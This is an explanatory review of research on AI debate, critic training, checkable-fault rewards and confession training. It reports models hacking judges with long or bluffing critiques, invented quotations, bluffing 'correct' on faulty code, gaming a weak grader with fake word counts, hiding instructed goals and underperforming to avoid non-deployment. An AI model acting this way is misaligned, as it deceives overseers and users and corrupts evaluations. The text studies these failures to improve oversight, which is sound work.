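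### Why the critic needed a word limit

Adding a critic created a second model that could hack the judge. When Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind set no word limit, the critic wrote much longer replies and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. They report that accuracy then collapsed, and they think this is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

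The limit applied only to the text the judge saw, and the critic could reason privately at any length. The critic lost reward in proportion to how far it exceeded the limit. This stopped it from winning by writing more, but may also have prevented it from explaining subtle errors properly. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

The limit didn't make the critic honest. Early in training, the critic with the "Honest Broker" prompt, which told it to confirm correct solutions, often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way as a critic told to make the strongest possible case against the solution.

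The critic gets no reward for confirming a correct solution that all eight votes favour, but it gets 0.125 for a quibble that turns one vote. Training therefore reinforces quibbling until the instruction in the prompt has little effect. The trained critic quibbled, for example, over whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. Such quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

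The critic also found real errors. In one debate, the proposer calculated the minimum of an expression at a value the variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the solution. In another debate, the solution was correct, but the critic claimed it contradicted itself in a special case. The judge checked that case and approved the solution.

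That defence depended on the judge's ability to check the critic's claims. In another experiment, the team switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then easily swayed, and the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals. Its valid points were nearly all about copying mistakes.

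Letting the proposer reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable but did not help the normal judge. With the weakened judge, the proposer's accuracy came close to what it had reached with the normal judge. The proposer also learned to use capitals and accuse its opponent in its replies.

### Convincing the judge of the truth

A better incentive wouldn't have helped these critics if they couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones. To test this, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on a fixed set of solutions with known answers, rewarding it when its own assessment was correct. It learned to classify the solutions reasonably well. The model could therefore at least learn to tell them apart, which suggests that incentives were part of the problem. The critics in the main experiment may still have lacked this ability, because they had never trained on true answers.

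The team then rewarded the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict. This should have encouraged honest criticism, but the critic learned slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent or too hard to change.

Training works by comparing rewards, so an unresponsive or inconsistent judge would slow learning. If the judge casts the same eight votes after a good critique as after a bad one, both earn the same reward. If its votes vary by chance, the bad critique will sometimes earn more. The task was also harder than the ordinary critic's, because the critic had to learn to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones, rather than just push every verdict towards "wrong".

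The value of rewarding truthful persuasion therefore depends on how reliably the truth persuades the judge. Zhou's experiment suggests that one way to improve this is to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to solve the problem and compare answers. This works only for questions the judge can solve, and debate is meant to help with those it can't.

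### Does the critic need training?

The group Arcadia Alignment studied optimisation without changing any model's weights. It used best-of-n selection, in which a player draws n of its messages and keeps the one that does best with the judge. For each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model acted as the judge and scored each solution paired with each of its critiques. The researchers could strengthen the proposer by drawing more solutions, or the critic by drawing more critiques.

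On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding one ordinary critique per solution removed this effect. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference in any of the three domains. Giving the proposer more room to think didn't explain debate's gains on programming and puzzles, but it helped more than debate did on formal proofs.

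The prompt forbade the critic to concede, so it called every solution wrong, and that verdict gave the judge no information. Its reasons could still be informative. For example, one faulty program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In one critique, the critic tried several small cases and concluded that the program happened to get them right, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In another, the critic pointed out that the program gives 6 instead of 4 for a star with two arms of length one, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

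The program does fail on that input, but the answer should be 5. The first step reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The critic found a real certificate but made a mistake in presenting it. The judge, which had to answer in one word, probably didn't check the arithmetic.

Selecting more strongly for damaging critiques helped on problems where the critic could sometimes find a failing input and hurt on one where it never could. These effects mostly cancelled out. In a follow-up comment on the study, a researcher reported that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit from more criticism may therefore come from reducing noise in the judge's scores.

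Other evidence favours training the critic. In preliminary DeepMind runs, debate did no better than having no critic when the critic wasn't trained alongside the proposer. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026), which used a game that verified the faults critics raised, also found that critics trained with the model they criticised worked better than fixed ones.

These results may be compatible. Picking the best of 20 solutions applies far less pressure than a long training run, so Arcadia's proposer may never have become good enough at fooling the fixed critic for a better critic to matter. Best-of-n selection also can't teach a model a trick on one problem that it then uses on every other. The models in the DeepMind runs learned such tricks easily. Rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards for true answers did, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem.

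### How empty criticism can discipline a proposer

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments with fixed models, most of debate's benefit came from whether the critic agreed with the solution. A critic trained to persuade the judge to reject solutions almost never agrees, so it can't help in that way, but proposers still improved with such critics.

The proposer's answers improved even when Kenton and colleagues told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented errors throughout training and the judge often believed it, but the proposer soon stopped following its instruction to give wrong answers. The proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without these instructions.

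Part of the explanation is that a proposer's training depends on differences between rewards. Wells and colleagues had the model make eight attempts at each problem and compared each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. Suppose six of the eight are right:

| | Before the critic turns harsh | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves a right solution | 95% | 35% |
| Judge approves a wrong solution | 65% | 5% |
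| Share of verdicts that are correct | 80% | 50% |
| Average reward | 0.875 | 0.275 |
| Right solution, compared with average | +0.075 | +0.075 |
| Wrong solution, compared with average | −0.225 | −0.225 |

The judge is now no more accurate than chance, but the proposer still learns the same thing on average because the harshness lowers every reward equally. In signal-detection terms, a change in the judge's criterion can ruin its verdicts and still leave a usable difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. Arcadia Alignment likewise notes that proposers can improve without judges becoming more accurate.

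The critic can learn only when its eight attempts get different results. If it wins every time, each attempt earns zero and it learns nothing. That fits the failure of the DeepMind runs without word limits but doesn't fully explain it, because with no signal at all, accuracy should have stopped rising rather than collapsed. The few votes that still varied may have rewarded something other than correctness, or training one model to rant as a critic may have made it worse at solving problems.

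The judge's errors also don't always cancel out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a problem in which the players have to learn from verdicts what the judge accepts. In some cases, k wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k, where d is the best guaranteed limit on mistakes with a perfect judge. Ten wrong verdicts might then lead to far more than ten mistakes. The paper also proves that in some cases opposed debaters can't learn the truth at all, but cooperating ones can after a fixed number of mistakes.

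Debate training can also fail in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models in a version of prover-estimator debate. Either the proposer learned to exploit weaknesses in the critic's probability estimates, or play collapsed into uninformative moves, much like babbling. Guan and Hou attribute this to a gap between the game's equilibrium and what training can reach. The models' limited ability is an equally good explanation, since they were small and sometimes failed even to state a valid probability.

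The fact that errors cancel explains how a proposer can learn despite a harsh critic, but not why it should learn more than with no critic. One possibility is that the critic's details are informative even though its verdict is not. The critic attacks every solution, but it can point to a real error only in a wrong one, and a judge that checks will punish that solution more. The proposer then does best by avoiding errors. The failing inputs in Arcadia's study and the real errors in the DeepMind transcripts support this explanation, but the bluffs before the weakened judge fit it less well.

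A critic's presence alone might also help. A proposer that writes "the critic can't find a flaw" gains little if a real critic then objects, and this hack disappeared from the DeepMind debates. Any objection may also make the judge check the solution for itself instead of following the proposer's reasoning. With a critic present, the normal judge kept working through solutions step by step. If this is the main way critics help, a standing instruction to distrust the solution might do almost as well, without the risk that a critic learns to hack the judge.

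Some of the benefit may come from slower training rather than from criticism. For stability, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Each step therefore changed the proposer less than in the runs without a critic, which would delay judge hacking even if the critic were useless. Accuracy levelled off and then held steady for more than half of the debate training, which suggests that delay doesn't explain all of the benefit. But the comparison still needs a run without a critic in which the proposer trains equally slowly.

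The proposer and critic also shared one set of weights, so practice at finding errors may have made the model better at avoiding them. That would explain why critics that weren't trained didn't help in the DeepMind runs, and it would not require the judge to learn anything from the critiques. Training the proposer and critic as separate models would test this explanation.

The choice between these explanations affects what developers should try to improve. The DeepMind team keeps only the proposer's first answer after training, and compares the critic to a defence attorney who may argue a case regardless of guilt. On that view, the critic's lies are acceptable if the proposer improves. But a critic trained this way objects to almost everything, which is a problem for anyone who wants to read the criticism itself.

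A direct test would be to show the judge a critique written for a different solution to the same problem, then train proposers on the resulting verdicts. If they improved as much as proposers trained with the matching critiques, the content of the criticism would not matter. If they improved less, the difference would measure how much of the improvement came from what the critic found.

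## Training critics on faults that can be checked

A critic whose reward depends on a judge's vote can learn to attack everything. Developers can instead reward only the faults that a program can confirm, for example by running the code on an input that the critic says will make it fail. But a useful critic must also be able to say that code is correct, and tests can't confirm that because they only reveal faults. To train the critic to approve sound work, developers therefore have to reward some approvals without checking them.

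### What an unchecked "correct" costs

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when such a reward teaches a model to approve faulty programs. They mixed short Python functions with copies that contained one small error. For example, one function calculates a term of an arithmetic progression as a + (n − 1) × d, and its faulty copy uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. The critic earns b for answering "correct", whether or not that is true. It earns r for answering "buggy" with an input on which the function and the original solution disagree. In the example above, the input a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2 works, because the original returns 9 and the faulty copy returns 7. "Buggy" without a working input earns nothing.

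On a faulty program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if its input works, which happens with probability p, so it earns pr on average. The training method compares several reviews of the same program and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If k of n reviews bluff, the expected margins over that average are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

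Whatever the mix, training favours the bluff if b is larger than pr and the honest attempt if pr is larger than b. This gives the simple rule that honesty survives when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the two code models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, supplied a working input in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so r must exceed b/0.735, or about 1.36b, for that model.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on seven combinations of model and task, including a logic task and school mathematics, where the unchecked option was "I don't know". No run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost every time. The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each code setting had only one run. Many training programs divide each margin by the spread of rewards in the group. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this would have lowered the threshold on one logic task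 to about r = b, but they didn't test it.

### The pull of sound programs

The simple rule leaves out the sound programs that the critic also reviews. On those, "correct" earns b and "buggy" earns nothing, so training makes "correct" more likely. Part of that change carries over to faulty programs, because the same model reviews both. To a first approximation, a training step makes honest verdicts on faulty programs more common only when

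$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_{\text{sound}}}{W_{\text{faulty}}}$$

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. Each W is the sum of h(1 − h) over one kind of program, where h is the chance that the model's verdict is "buggy". A program adds ¼ if the model gives each verdict half the time, and nothing if it always gives the same one. The spillover, s, is how much training on a sound program changes the verdicts on faulty ones, relative to training on another faulty program.

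For the Qwen model, the ratio of the two sums was 1.04 and s was 0.89, so κ was about 0.92. Its p̃ was 0.67, so r had to exceed 1.92b/0.67, or about 2.9b, for honesty to rise from the first step.

That requirement soon weakens. Once the model calls nearly all sound programs correct, W for those programs shrinks towards zero and κ shrinks with it, leaving only the simple rule. A run with a reward between the two thresholds should therefore get worse before it gets better. At pr/b = 1.25, the Qwen model's hit rate fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps, then climbed to 39% by step 100, so a developer who stopped at step 40 would have concluded that the reward didn't work.

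Leaving the sound programs out of training removed the dip. After 10 steps, the hit rate was 92%, compared with 26% with them included. But by step 30 the model no longer called any sound program correct. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, had a similar problem with a model that checked mathematics solutions. Most of its training examples were wrong solutions, and it tended to call every solution false until they balanced right and wrong examples. A critic that rarely sees sound work can therefore learn to condemn everything, even when its reward depends on the truth.

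### Paying too much

The spillover also works in the other direction. If r is large enough, training on faulty programs makes "buggy" more likely on sound ones, faster than training on the sound ones can correct it. This happens above a ceiling of

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} = 1 + \frac{W_{\text{sound}}}{s'\,W_{\text{faulty}}}$$

where s′ is the spillover from faulty programs to sound ones. For both code models, the ceiling was at about r = 3b. The Qwen model needed about 2.9b for honesty to rise from the start, so there was almost no reward that avoided both the early dip and the later false alarms.

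The table shows the verdicts at the end of training, which lasted 100 steps for every run except Phi-3.5-mini at 1.25, which lasted 200.

| pr/b | Qwen: faulty called buggy | Qwen: sound called correct | Phi: faulty called buggy | Phi: sound called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
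| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At pr/b = 3, where r was a little over 4b, both models objected to about half of the sound programs. If 30% of programs were faulty, a program the Qwen model objected to would have a 42% chance of being faulty, down from 59% before training. At pr/b = 1.25 the chance would be 85%, but the model would miss most of the faults.

False alarms matter less to a reader who can run the critic's input, because no input can expose a fault in a sound program. Multiplying the Qwen model's hit rate by the share of its inputs that worked suggests that it gave a working input for about 71% of faulty programs at pr/b = 3 and 59% at pr/b = 2. The larger reward may therefore be the better choice when a checker is available. But the checker in this experiment compared each program with a correct solution, which a programmer reviewing new code rarely has. A crash is clear evidence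 of a fault even without one, but if the program prints a number, someone has to know what the number should be.

### Learning to find faults before giving up

When pr/b is below 1, bluffing earns more reward on average than honest attempts, so honest attempts become rarer. But p, the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, can rise during training, because a checker rewards only the attempts that succeed and the model gets better at them. If p rises above b/r before the model stops making honest attempts, they become more frequent again. Otherwise the model goes on bluffing.

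To test whether the checking itself makes this difference, Bottman and Oblomkov compared it with random rewards. They used the logic task, in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules. The model received a reward of b for an unproved "yes", and r for a "no" with a complete list of the conclusions that do follow. In the control runs, a "no" received r at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate, whether or not its list was right. The average reward was therefore the same in both conditions at the start, but only the checker gave higher rewards for better lists.

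At pr/b = 0.95, four models trained with the checker first became less honest, and one fell to giving the right "no" only 6% of the time. They then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while the four models given random rewards ended at 1% or below. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the models trained with the checker ended honest, and none of the randomly rewarded ones did. The checker restored honesty only in a narrow range, since honesty collapsed in every run at pr/b = 0.80. Above the threshold, random rewards also kept models honest but didn't improve their lists.

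Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a generous reward and cutting it once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, they trained a model from the start at pr/b = 0.92, and it ended between 20% and 47% honest in three runs. They then added a first phase that rewarded only answers with valid evidence, which raised the model's success rate from 66% to 77%. After they switched to the earlier values of r and b, the model ended between 78% and 82% honest.

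The models that bluffed could still distinguish cases where the conclusion followed from cases where it didn't. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from a model's internal activity. When they applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, it still separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The internal signal had shifted, however, so the probe's original cutoff now put most of the "no" cases on the "yes" side.

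This suggests that the reward caused the bluffing, not a lack of ability. The probe shows that the information was present in the model, but not that the model used it when it bluffed. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't run the same test on the code models.

### When a second model has to check the reasons

No program can run a proof written in ordinary language. To stop their proof checker from inventing faults, Shao and colleagues therefore used a second grader, called a meta-verifier. It reads the checker's critique and judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. The full reward for the checker is

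$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where R_format is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, R_score is the original reward for matching the experts, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms are multiplied, a critique with the right score and entirely invented faults can earn nothing. If they were added, it would still earn part of the reward.

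With this reward, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's scores for proofs were just as accurate as before. That fits the theory that a checker can give the right score for the wrong reasons. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the checker had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the increase may come from exploiting the meta-verifier's flaws rather than from better critiques. New ratings from mathematicians would be better evidence.

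Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier on experts' ratings of earlier critiques. They argue that its task is easier than the checker's because confirming a named fault takes less work than finding one. By contrast, Yang and colleagues had a small model write training critiques after seeing the right answer, and filtered them only by whether they correctly judged the solution right or wrong. A critique with the right verdict and an invented reason could therefore stay in the training data.

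Shao and colleagues also trained a prover to grade its own proofs. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \times R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

R_Y is the separate checker's score for the proof, also written s, and s′ is the score the prover gives itself. Z is the prover's written assessment, which the meta-verifier rates. If the assessment gets full marks whenever the prover's grade is right, the rewards are:

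| Proof | Prover's grade for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1.00 |
| Sound | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

The prover no longer loses reward by admitting a fault, because the grade it gives itself doesn't affect the 0.76 share of the reward. Writing a sound proof still earns far more reward than admitting that a proof is bad.

But this reward doesn't encourage the prover to reveal its confidence. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to a proof being sound and 40% to the proof being fatally flawed. Its expected reward from the self-grading share is 0.144 if it gives itself 1, 0.12 if it gives itself 0.5, and 0.096 if it gives itself 0. It therefore does best by giving itself 1, just as it would if it assigned a 99% probability to the proof being sound.

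The trained prover's grades were informative. It made 32 attempts at each of a set of olympiad problems, and the separate checker scored the proofs it rated highest well above average. Shao and colleagues report that on the competition problems the prover couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs.

### Making the critic name one fault

Wu et al. rewarded a critic only when an outside check confirmed the fault it named. A model wrote short biographies, and the critic picked one claim it expected to be false. A program compared that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim was false, the critic earned 1 and the writer 0; otherwise, the writer earned 1 and the critic 0. For coding tasks, the critic proposed a test it expected the model's code to fail.

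With an 8-billion-parameter writer, the share of facts in the biographies that the program could confirm rose from 65% to 89%. A method that checked every fact, instead of only those the critic chose, reached 87% and needed nearly six times as many checks. In a test with a smaller writer, replacing the program's verdicts with random ones lowered the biographies' accuracy slightly, from 62% before training to 61%.

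The critic also had to keep learning. When Wu et al. froze the critic in the code experiment, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. The programming model had learned to avoid the faults the critic usually looked for. When the critic trained too, the share stayed above 39%.

This critic could not answer "no fault", so it could not bluff by giving a verdict that would go unchecked. But because it objected to every text, readers could learn nothing from an objection until the program had checked it.

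*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar requirement to compare models on questions that have no answer key. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions and answered each other's. The model that wrote a question then had to accept each answer or support its objection with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a wrong algebraic step that a judge could check from a short excerpt. It could also object that a key step was too vague to check, so a model couldn't protect a bad answer by writing it vaguely. Other models judged the objections, and people with a master's degree or doctorate decided cases where those models disagreed.

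If the judge makes no mistake, an upheld witness proves that the answer is wrong, but an answer can also be wrong when the critic produces no witness. Marro and colleagues estimated how much the critics missed by looking for contradictions among the answers that survived. In 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. Contradictions were most common when one of the answers came from GPT-3.5. This method can't detect an error that both answers share.

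Even weak models could judge the witnesses. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o replaced the human judges, the final ranking of the eight models barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.98. The weak judges also agreed with people on most individual objections, which matters because the ranking could have stayed much the same despite many wrong rulings. Marro and colleagues didn't train critics to win these rulings, so their results can't show whether judges this weak would still be reliable if a critic had been trained against them.

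### Rewarding better revisions

Developers can also avoid grading the criticism by checking the revised answer it leads to. A model answers a question, a critic comments, and the model revises its answer. The critic earns a reward if the revised answer is right, so the developer needs to know the right answer.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, tried three rewards of this kind on school mathematics:

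- **Correct revision.** The critic earns 1 if the revised answer is right.
- **Improvement.** The critic earns 1 if a wrong answer becomes right and loses 1 if a right answer becomes wrong.
- **Correction.** The critic earns 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and nothing otherwise.

With either the correct-revision reward or the improvement reward, the critic objected too rarely. It spoiled fewer right answers but corrected few wrong ones. Both rewards rank critiques of the same answer in the same order. About two-thirds of the first answers were right, so a critic that rarely objected probably lost little reward. With the correction reward, the critic objected too often and put more right answers at risk.

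The choice of reward can change how likely an error must be before a critic objects. Suppose that an objection leads the model to correct 20% of wrong answers and spoil 20% of right ones, and that the model keeps any answer the critic approves. With the reward for correct revision, the critic should object when an answer is more likely wrong than right. With the correction reward, it gains 1 for each repaired answer but loses only 0.2 for each spoiled one, so it should object whenever the chance of error exceeds 1 in 6. The critic would then object far more often, even though its ability to detect errors hadn't changed.

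None of the three rewards made the critic better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones, because as it got better at judging one kind of answer, it got worse at judging the other. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. They first rewarded it only for judging correctly whether the original answer was right. They then rewarded correct revisions too, but kept a smaller reward for the right verdict and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

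On competition mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the two-stage critic judged 82.8% of answers correctly. A critic without reinforcement learning judged 66.5% correctly, and two earlier methods that rewarded only revisions reached 65.1% and 69.3%. The model scored 36.9% without a critic, 44.5% and 46.1% after revising with the earlier methods, and 48.6% after revising with the two-stage critic.

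The model still scored almost 8 points higher with the critic that judged only 65.1% of answers correctly than with no critic. Improved revisions are therefore weak evidence that a critic can recognise errors. Some of the gain may have come from having a second attempt, since the model answered only once without a critic.

### Faults that nobody can demonstrate

A checker may not cover every kind of fault. A critic may rightly suspect that a program will fail under heavy use but have no input that demonstrates the failure. Under Bottman and Oblomkov's reward, the critic gets nothing for reporting that suspicion and b for answering "correct". If it can demonstrate only 20% of such faults, reporting them has the higher expected reward only when r exceeds 5b, far above the ceiling they found for their code models. Training on those faults alone would therefore teach the critic to call the faulty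 programs correct.

In practice, the effect may be less selective. On the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov separated the cases where the model's success rate was below b/r, so that bluffing had the higher expected reward, from those where it was above. Honesty fell and recovered together in both groups. The reward may therefore also keep a critic honest about some faults where bluffing has the higher expected reward, though this evidence comes from one small model on an artificial task.

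An unreliable checker can still be useful. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a mathematical model by Rad and colleagues in which training makes performance worse only if the checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. A meta-verifier could make some mistakes and still avoid this. But the model assumes the checker's error rates stay fixed, and they can rise if the critic learns what the checker overlooks.

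A developer could also train a critic on problems with known answers and then use it on problems without them. The two-stage critic of Xi and colleagues raised accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks it hadn't been trained on, from 70.7% to 78.3% on easy word problems and from 15.1% to 16.8% on questions about university-level theorems. This is some evidence of transfer, but the new problems were still mathematics with definite answers. Judging whether an experiment was worth running is a different kind of task, and Marro and colleagues warn against using their method where correctness is subjective.

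For faults that the critic can't demonstrate, a developer might offer a small reward for an unsupported objection. Bottman and Oblomkov report that Deng and colleagues do this with an AI judge of code, which earns little if it rejects a program without giving a working counterexample. If an unsupported objection earned more than b, the critic would do best to object to every sound program.

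## Training models to report their own failures

A reader who sees only the finished work can easily miss some failures. For example, a coding agent may have opened only half of the files it claims to have reviewed, or added a line of code just to pass one test. The model may be able to report these failures.

A model may leave a failure unreported because it can't tell that it failed, or because it knows but has an incentive to say nothing or claim success. Other empty criticism can have the same two causes.

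### A second output with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward self-reports separately from the work. After the model has answered a user, a system message asks it for a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. During training, a separate grader scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. The score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't reduce any reward the model got by cheating.

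The grader has no answer key, so the model could still lie to it. Suppose an honest report of a failure earns a reward of 1, while a false claim of success earns 1 if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches false claims with probability q, lying earns 1 − q on average. As long as admitting the failure doesn't lower the model's reward elsewhere, honesty earns more whenever q is above 0, even if the grader catches only one lie in twenty.

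Now suppose that an admission forfeits a task reward of T, which a liar keeps. Honesty then earns more only if

$$1 > T + (1 - q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > T$$

If T is 0.6, the grader has to catch more than 60% of lies, and if T is 1 or more, even a perfect grader can't make honesty the better choice. (If a liar also lost T when caught, the threshold would be T/(1 + T), or 38% in this example.)

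A real grader will also reject some honest confessions. If it accepts a share h of them, a model earns more by being honest when h is above 1 − q. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this condition is usually easy to meet. A model that cheated on a test can show how it did so, which makes its admission easy to check.

The grader must also reject false confessions. If it accepted every confession, training could teach the model to confess even when its work was sound, and its confessions would be as uninformative as the objections of a critic that flags everything.

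### Why a free admission can be believed

A statement against interest is credible because the speaker had a reason to withhold it. Confession training removes that reason. Rewarding accuracy can make the model's admissions credible instead, because it too can make them more likely after a failure than after a success.

Suppose 30% of answers contain a failure. A model that loses reward for admitting failures might confess to 5% of them and also confess on 0.1% of its sound answers. An answer with a confession would then have a 96% chance of containing a failure, and an answer without one would have a 29% chance. A model rewarded for accurate confessions might confess to 80% of its failures and on 5% of its sound answers. The chances would then be 87% with a confession and 8% without one. The second model's confessions are slightly weaker evidence of failure, but the reader learns far more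 overall from whether it confesses.

This works only as long as confessing doesn't lead to a penalty. If a developer used confessions to decide which answers to penalise in later training, the model might learn to confess less.

A model's honesty may also depend on what it expects a grader to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers took a model late in its reinforcement learning and trained it on invented documents in which OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. By the end, the model broke an explicit promise 87% of the time, far more often than when the documents reversed the two roles. The experiment tested promises, so the result may not extend to confessions.

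### What the tests of confessions found

OpenAI trained a now-superseded version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it broke instructions, then tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour such as cheating on tests, inventing facts and ignoring instructions. On average across these tasks, the model broke an instruction without confessing 4.4% of the time.

The 4.4% is the share of all tests in which the model misbehaved and didn't confess, so the share of failures it confessed to depends on how often it misbehaved. It would have confessed to 91% of its failures if it misbehaved in half of the tests, but only 78% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

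OpenAI reports that nearly all of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Making the model more honest wouldn't fix these cases. The model also confesses in the same conversation in which it did the work, where models tend to judge their own work leniently.

In another experiment, the team used a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The grader missed more and more of these failures. Yet the model confessed to a growing share of its failures, eventually nearly 100%. This fits the incentive calculation, because the grader could easily verify a wrong word count once the model had pointed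 it out.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. The training made the model more likely to name the instruction it had broken, and less likely to write that it was unsure, when it had misbehaved. It changed little in other cases, because the model already made few false confessions before it.

Confessions got worse on one test, in which the model was told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Most of these cases were borderline, but they show that a model can accurately report what it did but leave out why.

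### Confessions and written reasoning

Developers can also look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Barak and colleagues gave an AI monitor the confession, either instead of this reasoning or alongside it. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions helped in some. Many of the tests were a poor fit for confessions because they asked whether a hint had influenced the answer, not whether the model had broken a rule.

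A confession answers a fixed set of questions, so it may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A model's written reasoning can reveal such a problem by accident. But confessions still worked when the model answered without any written reasoning, so they might remain useful if future models reason in a form that people can't read.

### More honest or only more thorough?

OpenAI's tests encouraged the model to misbehave but not to lie about it afterwards. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) tested self-reports under direct pressure to lie. Its method, self-report fine-tuning, uses 770 short conversations. In each one, a user asks a factual question, the model gives a right or wrong answer, and the user asks whether that answer was true. The model always replies honestly. Li, Phuong and Tan trained GPT-4.1 on both the first answer and the honest reply, so it learned to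 make mistakes as well as to admit them.

They then gave the model a hidden goal and told it to keep the goal secret. In one task, the model played a tutor that had to get a suspicious link to the user. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model whether it had goals beyond helping the user. Without the training, the model denied it every time, which gave an F1 score of 0. With the training, the F1 score was 0.98, and the model falsely admitted to a hidden goal in at most 1% of the runs where it had none. By asking further questions, the interrogator recovered 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

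The hidden goals came from the model's instructions, and the model admitted to them whether or not it had achieved them. These results therefore don't show that self-report training would reveal a goal that a model had picked up during training, or one it didn't know it had.

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic has tested similar methods, argues that such training improves honesty only where the model would otherwise have lied. He says one of the researchers told him that self-report fine-tuning had almost no effect when it trained the model only on the honest follow-ups and not on the wrong answers. The model already answered those follow-ups honestly, so there was no lying to correct. Marks's group found that training models to stop lying on some topics raised their honesty on unrelated tests from 27% to 52%.

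By this argument, OpenAI's results may show that the model's confessions improved, but not that it became more honest. The starting model already confessed fairly well, and when OpenAI's researchers examined the cases where it failed to confess, they found no intentional omissions. Marks suspects that training made the model more thorough. OpenAI's researchers accept this possibility but don't rule out a gain in honesty. They also noticed that the grader preferred longer confessions and that false confessions rose slightly on some tests.

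The experiment with the weak grader is the best evidence against Marks, because the model had learned to deceive the grader in its answers. But the researchers didn't repeat the experiment without confession training. Marks expects that a model that learned the same deception without that training would still have admitted it when asked, in which case the confession reward would explain less of the result.

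### Does a separate channel help?

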